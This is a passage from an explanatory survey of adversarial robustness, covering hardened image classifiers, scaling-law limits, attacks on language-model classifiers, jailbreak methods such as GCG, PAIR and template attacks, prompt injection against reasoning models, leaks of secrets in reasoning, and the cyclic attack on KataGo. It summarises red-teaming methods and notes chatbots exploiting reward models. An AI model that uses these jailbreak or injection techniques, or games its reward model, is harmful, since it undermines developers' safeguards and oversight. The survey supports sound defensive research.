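Here f_old(x) is the original CLIP's embedding of an unaltered picture. The inner search looks for the altered picture whose new embedding is furthest from f_old(x), and training then moves that embedding closer to f_old(x).

Because the new encoder's embeddings are similar to the original's, developers can swap it into an existing vision-language model. *Robust CLIP* (2024) did this with LLaVA, using an encoder adversarially trained with a budget of 4/255. LLaVA then withstood the paper's attack and still gave good answers. The language model was no larger or more knowledgeable than before, so the improvement came from adversarial training rather than greater generality.

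### What size adds to adversarial training

Larger models resist optimised attacks better once they have been trained on such attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lets readers see the effects of size and training separately. It measures robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly under attack, mainly with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. It also records the lower result when someone has found a stronger attack on a particular model.

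The three hardened networks below come from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021). They were trained on the same number of generated images and differ mainly in size and design. The test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with an attack budget of 8/255.

| Network | Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | ordinary | 94.78% | 0.0% |
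| PreActResNet-18 (smallest) | adversarial | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | adversarial | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (largest) | adversarial | 88.74% | 66.10% |

Adversarial training raised WideResNet-28-10's accuracy under attack from 0% to 63%, with no change in architecture. The largest adversarially trained network scored less than eight percentage points higher than the smallest.

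Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, worked out how far this could go. They adversarially trained networks with between 6 and 316 million weights on as many as 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 pictures of varying quality. They then fitted the loss under attack with a formula that researchers also use for language models:

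L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E.

N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training pictures. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinite data. In the full version, B and E also depend on how realistic the artificial pictures are.

The formula shows why a larger network isn't automatically more robust. If D stays fixed, increasing N doesn't change the second term. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Using the same amount of computation, they trained a network of 79 million weights on more images and raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their largest network reached 73.71%.

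Further progress would take much more time and computation. Each training picture needs its own ten-step attack, so a round of adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Training the best network already took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that robust accuracy would level off at around 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations even with an unlimited supply of perfect pictures. That is nearly a billion times as many as the best network used, and would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

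These figures are extrapolated across nine orders of magnitude from one family of networks and one dataset of small images. Different versions of the formula gave similar limits, which is reassuring, but they were all fitted to much the same experiments. Bartoldson and colleagues expect that better designs and training methods would reduce the compute required, so the estimate is best read as a forecast for current methods.

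### Whether people would do better

Part of the 90% ceiling may come from the test rather than from a permanent weakness in the networks. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people to classify the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network had misclassified, with no tight time limit. If the people would also have recognised every attacked picture that the network got right, their average score on the whole test would be 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling.

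Bartoldson and colleagues counted 727 of the pictures as invalid because the attack had changed them so much that the original label no longer fitted. In about two fifths of these, the attack had made the picture look so convincingly like something else that most participants made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the people's estimated score to 96.46%.

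The close match with the predicted ceiling may be partly luck. The three people were members of the research team, and some of the tiny pictures are hard to recognise even before an attack. The comparison also favours people, since the attack was designed to fool the network, not the participants. Still, to score 100% on this test, a network would have to give the original label to pictures that no longer show that object.

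Bartoldson and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same 2,629 pictures, which had fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier. GPT-4, a far more general model, classified 44.12% correctly, compared with about 64% for the average person. The researchers don't report how GPT-4 did on the unaltered versions, so it isn't clear how many of its errors the attack caused.

### The best results so far

The table gives the highest robust accuracies that RobustBench listed in April 2026 for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. The ImageNet result is the highest in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July survey of the leaderboard. The last column shows the best accuracy that Bunzel found for any ordinary model.

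| Collection | Budget (ε) | Best robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered pictures | Best ordinary model, unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

The CIFAR-10 leader is still the 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranked it first in June 2026. The 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% on the same leaderboard, so robust accuracy has improved by about 30 points. But under attack, the best network still misclassifies one picture in four, on a ten-category task that ordinary models have almost solved. The ImageNet score isn't directly comparable, because the attacker can make changes only half as large.

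The ImageNet score may also be slightly too high. The network uses MeanSparse, an operation added after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a MeanSparse network scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would be the record, but only 73.10% against an attack adapted to MeanSparse. The same network without MeanSparse scores 73.71%, so the apparent gain disappeared, as it did on CIFAR-100. Bunzel gives only the AutoAttack result for ImageNet, so much of MeanSparse's gain there could also disappear under an adapted attack.

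Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared 184 hardened models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found an average loss of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the type of attack. On ImageNet the average was 8.5 points. Developers who want the most capable model therefore have a reason to skip adversarial training, and without it a larger, more accurate model could easily be less robust than a smaller one.

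### A defence without adversarial training

All the leading results depend on adversarial training in some way. A network that became robust just by learning to see more as people do would give us more reason to hope that general improvements in vision will bring robustness. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to build one.

Their idea comes partly from the small, constant movements of the human eye, which mean it never sees exactly the same image twice. They gave a classifier four copies of each picture at once, at resolutions from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, with random noise, shifts and changes of contrast and colour. An attacker then has to find a change that works at every resolution.

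They also noticed that when an attack makes a network's final layer classify a dog as a car, the earlier layers often still represent it as a dog. So they trained a small classifier on each of several layers and combined the results with a voting rule called CrossMax. The rule first adjusts the scores so that no layer or category can dominate through extreme values alone. It then ranks the layers' scores for each category and uses, for example, the third highest, so fooling only one or two layers does little to help an attacker.

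Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at a perturbation limit of 8/255, without adversarial training. With some adversarial training, the figures rose to 78% and 51%, well above the records at the time. When they attacked the network without tightly limiting the size of the changes, the changes looked like the target object, as they do with hardened networks. They took this as support for their hypothesis that a model is robust if the attacks on it make sense to people.

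*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) found that most of this robustness was illusory and came from gradient masking. A defence masks its gradients when they no longer point towards nearby adversarial examples, so PGD fails to find examples that do exist. Here the random changes made the loss jump between neighbouring images, and CrossMax made the gradients even less useful.

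Zhang and colleagues confirmed the problem by retraining the network's last layer so that every picture was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one only 60% of the time. They then strengthened the attack in stages, testing each version on 100 pictures.

| Attack, with each row from the fourth onwards building on the one before | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
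|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack built on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaged over many random versions of the picture | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single improvement on CIFAR-10 came from building the attack on a slightly different network and transferring it to the real one. This worked better than attacking the real network directly, which is a typical sign of gradient masking. All the techniques were already well known.

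The first version of this re-evaluation had a serious error: each stage of its multi-stage attack measured the 8/255 budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original picture. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that some changes had reached 160/255, twenty times the limit, and argued that the defence keeps some robustness when the attacker respects the budget. The figures above come from the corrected version. In it, the defence does slightly better than an ordinary network, which scores 0% on CIFAR-10, but far worse than Mądry and colleagues' method, which scores 44%.

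The result also counts against the hypothesis that attacks that make sense to people indicate robustness, since some of the changes that defeated this network were easy to interpret. Zhang and colleagues did not test the adversarially trained versions, for which Fort and Lakshminarayanan had claimed 78% and 51%, because neither the models nor their training code was public.

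## Are larger language models, or models that reason longer, harder to attack directly?

For image models, adversarial training made far more difference to robustness than size did. Testing this on language models requires models that differ in little but size, and a task that even the smallest can do. Harmful requests are a poor task because very small chatbots often answer them without any attack. A person or a second model must also judge whether each answer is harmful, and either can be wrong.

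In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) avoided both problems by turning language models into classifiers. They replaced the part of each model that chooses the next word with one that chooses between two labels, and trained the result on 20,000 examples. The six tasks were to decide whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive, which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful, which is more harmless, whether two passwords match, and which of two words is longer. Even the smallest model classified 98% of the emails correctly. An attack counted as a success only if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one, so mistakes on unaltered text didn't make a model look less robust.

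Most of the models came from Pythia, a family trained on the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) at every size, so any difference between two Pythia models comes from size rather than broader training. The classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion weights. Howe and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5, a newer family trained on far more text, at sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion weights.

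All three attacks add a short string to the text. The simplest tries random strings until one works. GCG, which Zou and colleagues used to build their suffixes, uses the model's gradient to choose which tokens to replace. Howe and colleagues ran GCG separately on each text, which makes it stronger than a search for one suffix that works on every text. The third attack, BEAST, builds a string one token at a time, keeps the seven most damaging versions at each step, and needs no gradient.

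### Size without safety training

Whether larger models were harder to fool depended on the task. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, the Pythia model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than the one with 124 million, and on the word-length task size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat harder to fool on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam, and they showed no clear improvement on helpfulness.

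Size had a steadier effect in the one test that used harmful requests. Howe and colleagues attacked the chat versions of Qwen2.5, and each model was more robust than the next smaller one. Unlike the classifiers, these models had already been through safety training. Howe and colleagues think larger models learn more from such training, and they tested this idea on the classifiers.

### What larger models learn from being attacked

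In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked the current version of a classifier and added 200 altered texts to a growing pool. They then trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary text. They made the attack stronger from round to round because a fixed attack soon stopped finding texts that fooled the classifier. On several tasks, five rounds cut the success rate of the GCG attack from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, the rate fell below 5% at every model size.

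Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computation that they needed more overall. A large model that started out more robust kept its advantage but did not increase it.

The larger models did have an advantage when the attack differed from those used in training, which had all put their string at the end of the text. When Howe and colleagues moved the string to 90% of the way through, larger Pythia models kept most of their protection on the spam task, while the smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When they put the string at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. Scale seems to help a model apply what it has learned to new attacks only when they differ slightly from the ones in training.

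### When attacker and defender both spend more

Attackers can also use more computation. Howe and colleagues found that attack success rises smoothly with the computation an attacker spends, and described the trend with a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a · log₁₀(κ) + b.

Here ρ is the success rate, κ is the attacker's computation, and a and b depend on the model, the task and the attack. Suppose a is 0.5 and an attack works 1% of the time. Using 100 times as much computation multiplies the odds of success by 10, so the attack works about 9% of the time.

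They worked out how much computation an attacker must use on a single text to succeed 2% of the time, and how that amount grows as the developer uses more computation for adversarial training. In every model they studied, it grew more slowly than the developer's computation, so the attacker gains when both sides double theirs. For example, if the computation an attacker needs rose with the square root of the developer's, a developer who used four times as much would only double what the attacker needs.

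Howe and colleagues nevertheless suggest that defenders could win in the long run. With the same amount of adversarial training, larger models took more compute to attack. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it.

This forecast assumes that the trend continues well beyond the 12 billion weights of the largest Pythia model, and that developers keep increasing their adversarial training as well as the size of their models. It also assumes that attackers keep using roughly the attack that the developer trained against. Howe and colleagues found that the balance was worse for the defender when the attack was new or the string was in a new place. Finally, it assumes that the attacker has to search on the large model itself. If a string found with little compute on a small model also works on the large one, the compute needed to attack the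 large model directly matters much less.

### Why cost and success rate can diverge

Larger models can take much more effort to attack, even though attacks on them still succeed nearly as often. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured both effort and success rate on the chat versions of Qwen2.5, using 200 harmful requests and up to ten steps per attack. They compared GCG with two less demanding methods, JailBroken and PAIR. JailBroken picks from eight ready-made templates, such as role-play or an encoded version of the request. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request based on the target's response.

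The table gives the average computation needed before half the attacks succeeded, in trillions of arithmetic operations, followed by the success rate after ten steps.

| Attack | 0.5 billion weights | 3 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailBroken (templates) | 8.2; 99% | 13.4; 98% | 22.8; 94% |
| PAIR (rewriting) | 15.5; 99% | 33.9; 97% | 38.9; 97% |
| GCG (gradient search) | 20.0; 99% | 173.7; 81% | 399.7; 73% |

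GCG used 20 times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest, and its success rate was about a quarter lower. The less compute-intensive attacks used 2.5 to 2.8 times as much on the largest model and succeeded almost as often as on the smallest.

Two models can have the same attack success rate even if one takes more effort to attack, because the rate measures only whether an attack worked before the attempts ran out. If one chatbot complies on the first attempt and another on the tenth, the attack has a 100% success rate on both after ten attempts, although the second took ten times the effort.

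The increases also depend on how much computation each attempt takes. Each step of GCG runs the target model more than a hundred times, and a model with about 15 times the weights needs about 15 times the computation for each run. Much of the twentyfold increase would therefore appear even if both models failed after the same number of steps. JailBroken queries the target once per attempt, and most of its computation goes to a separate judge model, which is the same for every target. Its smaller increase probably reflects extra attempts more than extra computation per attempt.

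Making one attack harder protects a model only if attackers have no easier option. On the largest Qwen2.5 model, JailBroken reached 50% success with about a seventeenth of the effort GCG took, so making GCG harder achieves little. Attackers can also run GCG on a small model and reuse the suffixes it finds on other models. When Ehghaghi and colleagues did this with the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the suffixes worked 15% of the time on Qwen3-8B, a newer and larger model.

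A determined attacker might succeed more often than these rates suggest. GCG ran for only ten steps, whereas Howe and colleagues ran it for up to 128, and none of the three methods was designed around a particular model's defences. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks broke 12 defences that had seemed almost perfect in earlier tests.

### The same model at different stages of training

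Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared models of the same size with different training. They used Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion weights whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The base model had only learned to predict text. The next stage taught it to imitate good answers, the one after that trained it on preferences between pairs of answers, and the last rewarded it for correct answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

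| Version of Tulu 3 | JailBroken | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After imitation | 50% | 42% | 31% |
| After preference training | 67% | 75% | 52% |
| After training on checkable answers | 90% | 79% | 54% |

Template attacks worked nearly twice as often on the final version as on the version trained only by imitation. Increasing the size of Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 7 billion weights changed the same attack's success rate by only five percentage points. These results come from different models, but they suggest that one round of training can reduce robustness more than a large increase in model size would improve it.

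The pattern also conflicts with Meade and colleagues' finding that models trained on preferences resisted suffixes better than models trained by imitation. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data for Tulu 3 contained few adversarial requests. If so, whether the training examples include attacks matters more than the training method.

Even training aimed at safety can have mixed effects. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B that its developers trained further to resist harmful requests written in ordinary language. After this training, PAIR's success rate fell from 98% to 75% and JailBroken's barely changed, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute GCG's rise to the lack of strange strings like the ones it produces in the training examples.

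*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) found similar gaps in models that score text. One kind is the reward model, which rates a chatbot's answers during training so that the chatbot learns to produce highly rated ones. The chatbot can act as an attacker by learning to produce bad answers that the reward model scores highly. An attack succeeds if it makes the reward model score an answer that people rejected higher than the one they preferred, so researchers don't have to judge whether anything is harmful.

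Tamber and colleagues found that training against one kind of attack, such as swapping words, often failed to protect against others, such as inserting an unrelated sentence. Combining several kinds of training worked better and made chatbots less likely to exploit the reward model. It also improved the models' ordinary performance, whereas adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate. Tamber and colleagues gave their word-swapping attacks up to 512 steps, because models could look more robust than they were when the attacker had fewer.

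### The gap between attacker and target

An attacker can use GCG without understanding the target, but needs some skill to write persuasive requests. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this skill matters by having language models try to jailbreak one another as a person would. It compared more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models of different families and sizes.

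More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Attackers that scored higher on the social science questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, also tended to succeed more often, which makes sense if jailbreaking depends partly on persuasion. Panfilov and colleagues used these trends to predict an attack's success rate from the difference in capability between attacker and target.

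This is some of the better evidence that capable models are harder to attack, but the protection depends on how capable the attacker's model is. If a developer tests each new model with the same automated attacker, the success rate will fall from one generation to the next, and the models will seem to be getting safer. An attacker who also upgrades to the latest model may see no decline. The falling success rate could also partly reflect safety training, which has tended to improve along with capability.

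The capability gap may help explain why other tests of size disagree. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiments, PAIR used a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights to write its requests, so the attacker was at least as large as every Qwen2.5 target. PAIR succeeded at least 97% of the time on all of them. In the prompt-injection competitions, where people wrote the attacks, a model's capability was a poor predictor of its robustness. People may still be skilled enough at this kind of attack that differences between the models hardly matter. If Panfilov and colleagues are right, that could change as models become more capable than the people who test them, and a failed attack by a person would then be weaker evidence that a model is safe.

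### What longer reasoning adds

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can vary how much they write without changing the models' weights. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with two of the company's models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They did not train the models against the attacks.

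Many of their tests used arithmetic. The model had to solve a problem while ignoring a marked block of text, where the attacker could write almost anything. The attacker tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the correct answer plus one. One attack filled the block with many examples of the wrong behaviour. Longer blocks made it more effective, but for any given length its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Zaremba and colleagues saw the same trend when they hid instructions in a web page that the model had to consult. Longer reasoning helped Kimi K2 much less in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe.

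Longer reasoning did not protect o1-preview and o1-mini against every attack. When a smaller, weaker reasoning model rewrote harmful requests, it nearly always succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target reasoned. The attacker usually began by removing any sign of bad intent, turning a request for help with a harmful act into a general question on the same subject. Zaremba and colleagues argue that answering such a question often breaks no rule, and that the automatic judge was too strict. If so, the results are weak evidence about robustness, though they do show that more reasoning can't settle cases in which the rules are unclear.

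Tests with human attackers gave a more favourable result. Forty testers tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful attacks at each level, then tried the attacks from each level on the other four.

| Level of reasoning | Success of attacks found at other levels | Average attempts per successful attack |
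|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

The highest level of reasoning roughly doubled the effort an attack took. But the middle levels hardly differed, and with 20 attacks at each level, some of the variation may be due to chance. At the highest level, an attacker could still expect about one success in 23 attempts.

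Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini think less than usual, which left it more vulnerable, though the same prompt worked less well on o1-preview. At all but the lowest reasoning setting, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. In some of these cases, the model was stuck in an unproductive loop. More reasoning helps on average, but an attacker may be able to steer a model towards the cases where it doesn't.

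### When the reasoning itself is exposed

OpenAI hides its models' reasoning from users. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion weights, whose reasoning anyone can read. They controlled how long each model reasoned by either cutting it off at a limit or prompting it to continue, with limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

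The results agree well with those from OpenAI when only the final answer is judged. With the longest reasoning, the model QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of injected instructions, up from about 35% with the shortest. It also kept a secret password from attackers about 80% of the time, up from 60%. Longer reasoning made little difference on harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every length.

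In the prompt-injection test, the model had explicit instructions not to follow any other instructions in the data, and Wu and colleagues think longer reasoning helped it apply that rule. Zaremba and colleagues describe the benefit similarly. For a model to behave safely, there must be a rule, the model must know it, and it must be able to tell its instructions apart from the material it is reading. Reasoning helps the model apply the rule to an unfamiliar case, but it can't make up for a rule that is missing or vague.

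The trend reversed when Wu and colleagues also counted what appeared in the reasoning. In one model, R1-Qwen-14B, the share of prompt-injection cases with clean reasoning fell from about 90% at the shortest reasoning length to below 20% at the longest. Leaks of secret passwords also became much more common, and robustness on harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% across the models.

Wu and colleagues explain this with a simple probability argument. If each token has at least a small chance p of revealing something harmful, the chance that this happens somewhere in L tokens is at least

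1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

With p at one in 10,000, the chance is about 1% for 100 tokens and about 80% for 16,000.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A thief can use a password that appears in the reasoning as easily as one in the answer, but an injected instruction in the reasoning may do no harm, since the model might mention it only to reject it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the sharp fall in the prompt-injection test is therefore less worrying than it looks.

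Hiding the reasoning removes part of the risk, but some models can use tools while they reason, so an attack can cause harm before the model gives an answer. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models, which had no real tools, that they could call outside services while reasoning. As one model's token limit rose from 100 to 8,000, the share of cases in which it made an unsafe call rose from 0% to about 13%. Attackers can also sometimes extract hidden reasoning. In a public contest, participants did so at least ten times each for o1-preview and o1-mini, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

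### Reasoning about what a model misperceives

Longer reasoning doesn't always make a model more consistent, even when nobody is attacking it. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models still answered correctly after small natural changes to test questions, such as a spelling mistake, a negation or a more casual style. Larger models were more robust only to surface changes such as spelling. On some tasks, the reasoning models GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 were less consistent than models without built-in reasoning, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

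Pictures pose a different problem, because a model can only reason about what its image encoder passes on. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 on pictures that other researchers had altered, by at most 16/255 of the pixel range, to fool Bard, an earlier Google chatbot. More reasoning improved o1's accuracy on both the altered and unaltered pictures. Because the alterations weren't designed to fool o1, the experiment tested transfer rather than direct attack.

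*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested white-box attacks on vision-language models and found that reasoning helped only when the model was already fairly robust. InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B gained little from longer reasoning under attack. The researchers then adversarially trained its image encoder, using the same kind of training that had made LLaVA more robust, and longer reasoning began to help significantly. The attacks had probably distorted the original encoder's output so much that the language model had little correct information to reason from.

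## Does superhuman skill bring robustness? The case of Go

In language models, skill and breadth tend to rise together, but the best programs for the board game Go play far better than any person and can do nothing else. If these programs are still easy to trick, then skill alone doesn't make a system robust, though breadth might still help.

Go should also be a favourable case for the defender. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, point out that an attacker can only make legal moves, whereas an attacker of an image classifier can choose among a vast number of pixel changes. Playing Go well also does not inherently conflict with resisting attack. A Go program learns by playing against an opponent that is trying to beat it, which resembles adversarial training.

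### Training a program to beat one opponent

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. KataGo's neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. KataGo then searches ahead by trying promising moves and likely replies. Without search, the 2022 version played like a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that it was better than any human once it searched more than about 128 positions per move.

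The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play many games against a fixed copy of KataGo. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers therefore had to be able to run that network on any position, but they didn't need its weights or gradients.

The adversary's network was much smaller than KataGo's and started with random weights. It would have learned little from losing every game, so the researchers first matched it against early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it was winning often enough, they moved it on to stronger versions and then gave KataGo more search. They also tracked how much compute its training used, because a program that trained for longer than KataGo might beat it just by being better at Go.

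The first adversary, trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. It took one corner of the board and left scattered stones in the area KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, as players do when they see nothing left to gain, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules KataGo had trained on, the scattered stones prevented it from scoring the territory around them. On average, KataGo's network predicted a win by about 134 points just before it lost by 86.

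People would normally agree to remove such stones before counting, so this win looks like a technicality. It was also easy to prevent. Even when the adversary could simulate KataGo's search exactly, its win rate fell to 88% when KataGo searched eight positions per move and to 8% when it searched 16. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost every test game. But training a new adversary against this patched version revealed a much more serious weakness.

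### The cyclic attack

Players of Go take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group. A player captures an opponent's group by filling every empty point next to it, so a large group is in danger if the opponent surrounds it and it has no safe space inside. The attack works like this:

1. The adversary places a small group of stones that looks certain to be lost.
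2. KataGo surrounds this group, and its surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from the outside, while KataGo mostly plays elsewhere.
4. KataGo fails to rescue the ring, for example by capturing the small group inside it. The adversary captures the whole ring, which is usually large enough to decide the game.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before the tenth move. The adversary began to surround the ring at about move 74, and KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move until move 189. The researchers think someone who had played for only a few months might have found that move. In most of these games, KataGo's estimate stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the last move.

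Wang and colleagues also tested whether the ring shape itself causes the mistake. In a position from a real game, they changed the colour of one stone. This broke the ring but left the best next move the same and the score almost unchanged. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

The cyclic adversary won 95.7% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 positions per move, and 97.3% against the unpatched version. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, though Tseng and colleagues later put the figure at 10% because they used a higher estimate of KataGo's training computation. An earlier version of the adversary, trained for about half as long, won 94% of its games.

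### Whether more search fixes the mistake

Giving KataGo more search lowered the adversary's win rate, but the adversary still won 82% of games when KataGo searched a million positions per move and 72% when it searched ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Each rate comes from only 50 games, so the true values could be more than ten percentage points higher or lower.

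To test how much search helps, Wang and colleagues took ten board positions in which KataGo had made its losing mistake after searching 1,600 positions. When it searched 500,000, it found a winning move in eight of the ten. They then took five board positions from games KataGo had lost while searching a million positions per move, and let it search a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five.

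The harder positions partly reflect how the adversary learned. When it trained against versions of KataGo that searched more, it set traps that took longer to close. In games where KataGo searched ten million positions, the capture came about 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape, compared with 6.4 in games with much less search. Tests of longer reasoning in language models can miss the risk that an adversary will adapt in this way if they use a fixed set of attacks.

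### A circle of wins

The adversary is a very poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 online games against the public, it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. The relation is non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors.

The circle matters because it rules out the explanation that the adversary is simply stronger than KataGo. It also shows what training by self-play can miss. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss −1, and let u(π′, π) be the average score of player π′ against player π when they alternate colours. The exploitability of π is

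the maximum, over every possible opponent π′, of u(π′, π).

A perfect player has an exploitability of 0, because no opponent can do better than break even against it. The worst possible value is 1. Even a player with serious weaknesses scores 0 on average against a copy of itself. For example, someone who always plays rock draws every game against another person who does the same, but loses every game to paper. A 97.3% win rate for the adversary corresponds to a score of about 0.95, so KataGo's exploitability at that level of search is at least that high.

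There were two reasons to expect KataGo to be more robust. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and that earlier researchers had argued that cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A become rarer in games like Go as players improve. KataGo is a clear exception at a very high level of skill. One possible complication is that the adversary chose its moves against people as if they would reply like KataGo, though Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human players would have helped it much.

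### Transfer to other Go programs

If only KataGo had this weakness, we could conclude less about skilled systems in general. Wang and colleagues therefore tried the same adversary, without further training, on Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

| Target | Positions searched per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo (unpatched) | 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| Leela Zero | up to 40,000 | 6.1% (8 of 132 games) |
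| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 | 3.5% (5 of 142 games) |

The extra search by the other two programs can't explain most of the drop, since the adversary still beat KataGo 82% of the time when KataGo searched a million positions. A more likely reason is that the adversary kept predicting KataGo's replies when its opponent replied differently. The trap takes more than a hundred moves to set up, so it can go wrong at many points. Still, a player this weak would normally have almost no chance against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, so its 13 wins suggest that both programs share KataGo's weakness.

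Attacks also transferred unevenly between versions of KataGo, and greater skill didn't always protect a version. An attack that worked on an early, weak version playing without search did poorly against later ones. But the finished adversary, which won every game against the 2022 version playing without search, also did poorly against the early version. Wang and colleagues think the early version made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and that some of these happened to save the ring.

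### A person using the same strategy

Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked program on a public Go server, a modified KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also won when he gave it three, five and nine extra stones at the start. According to Wang and colleagues, a professional with nine extra stones would win virtually every game against any opponent.

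A match in July 2026 shows how unusual this is. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start, The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports. Before the match, Shin had said that winning an even game was "currently impossible", according to IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. He won the deciding game by focusing on territory and avoiding aggressive fights, whereas Pelrine had relied on a specific flaw.

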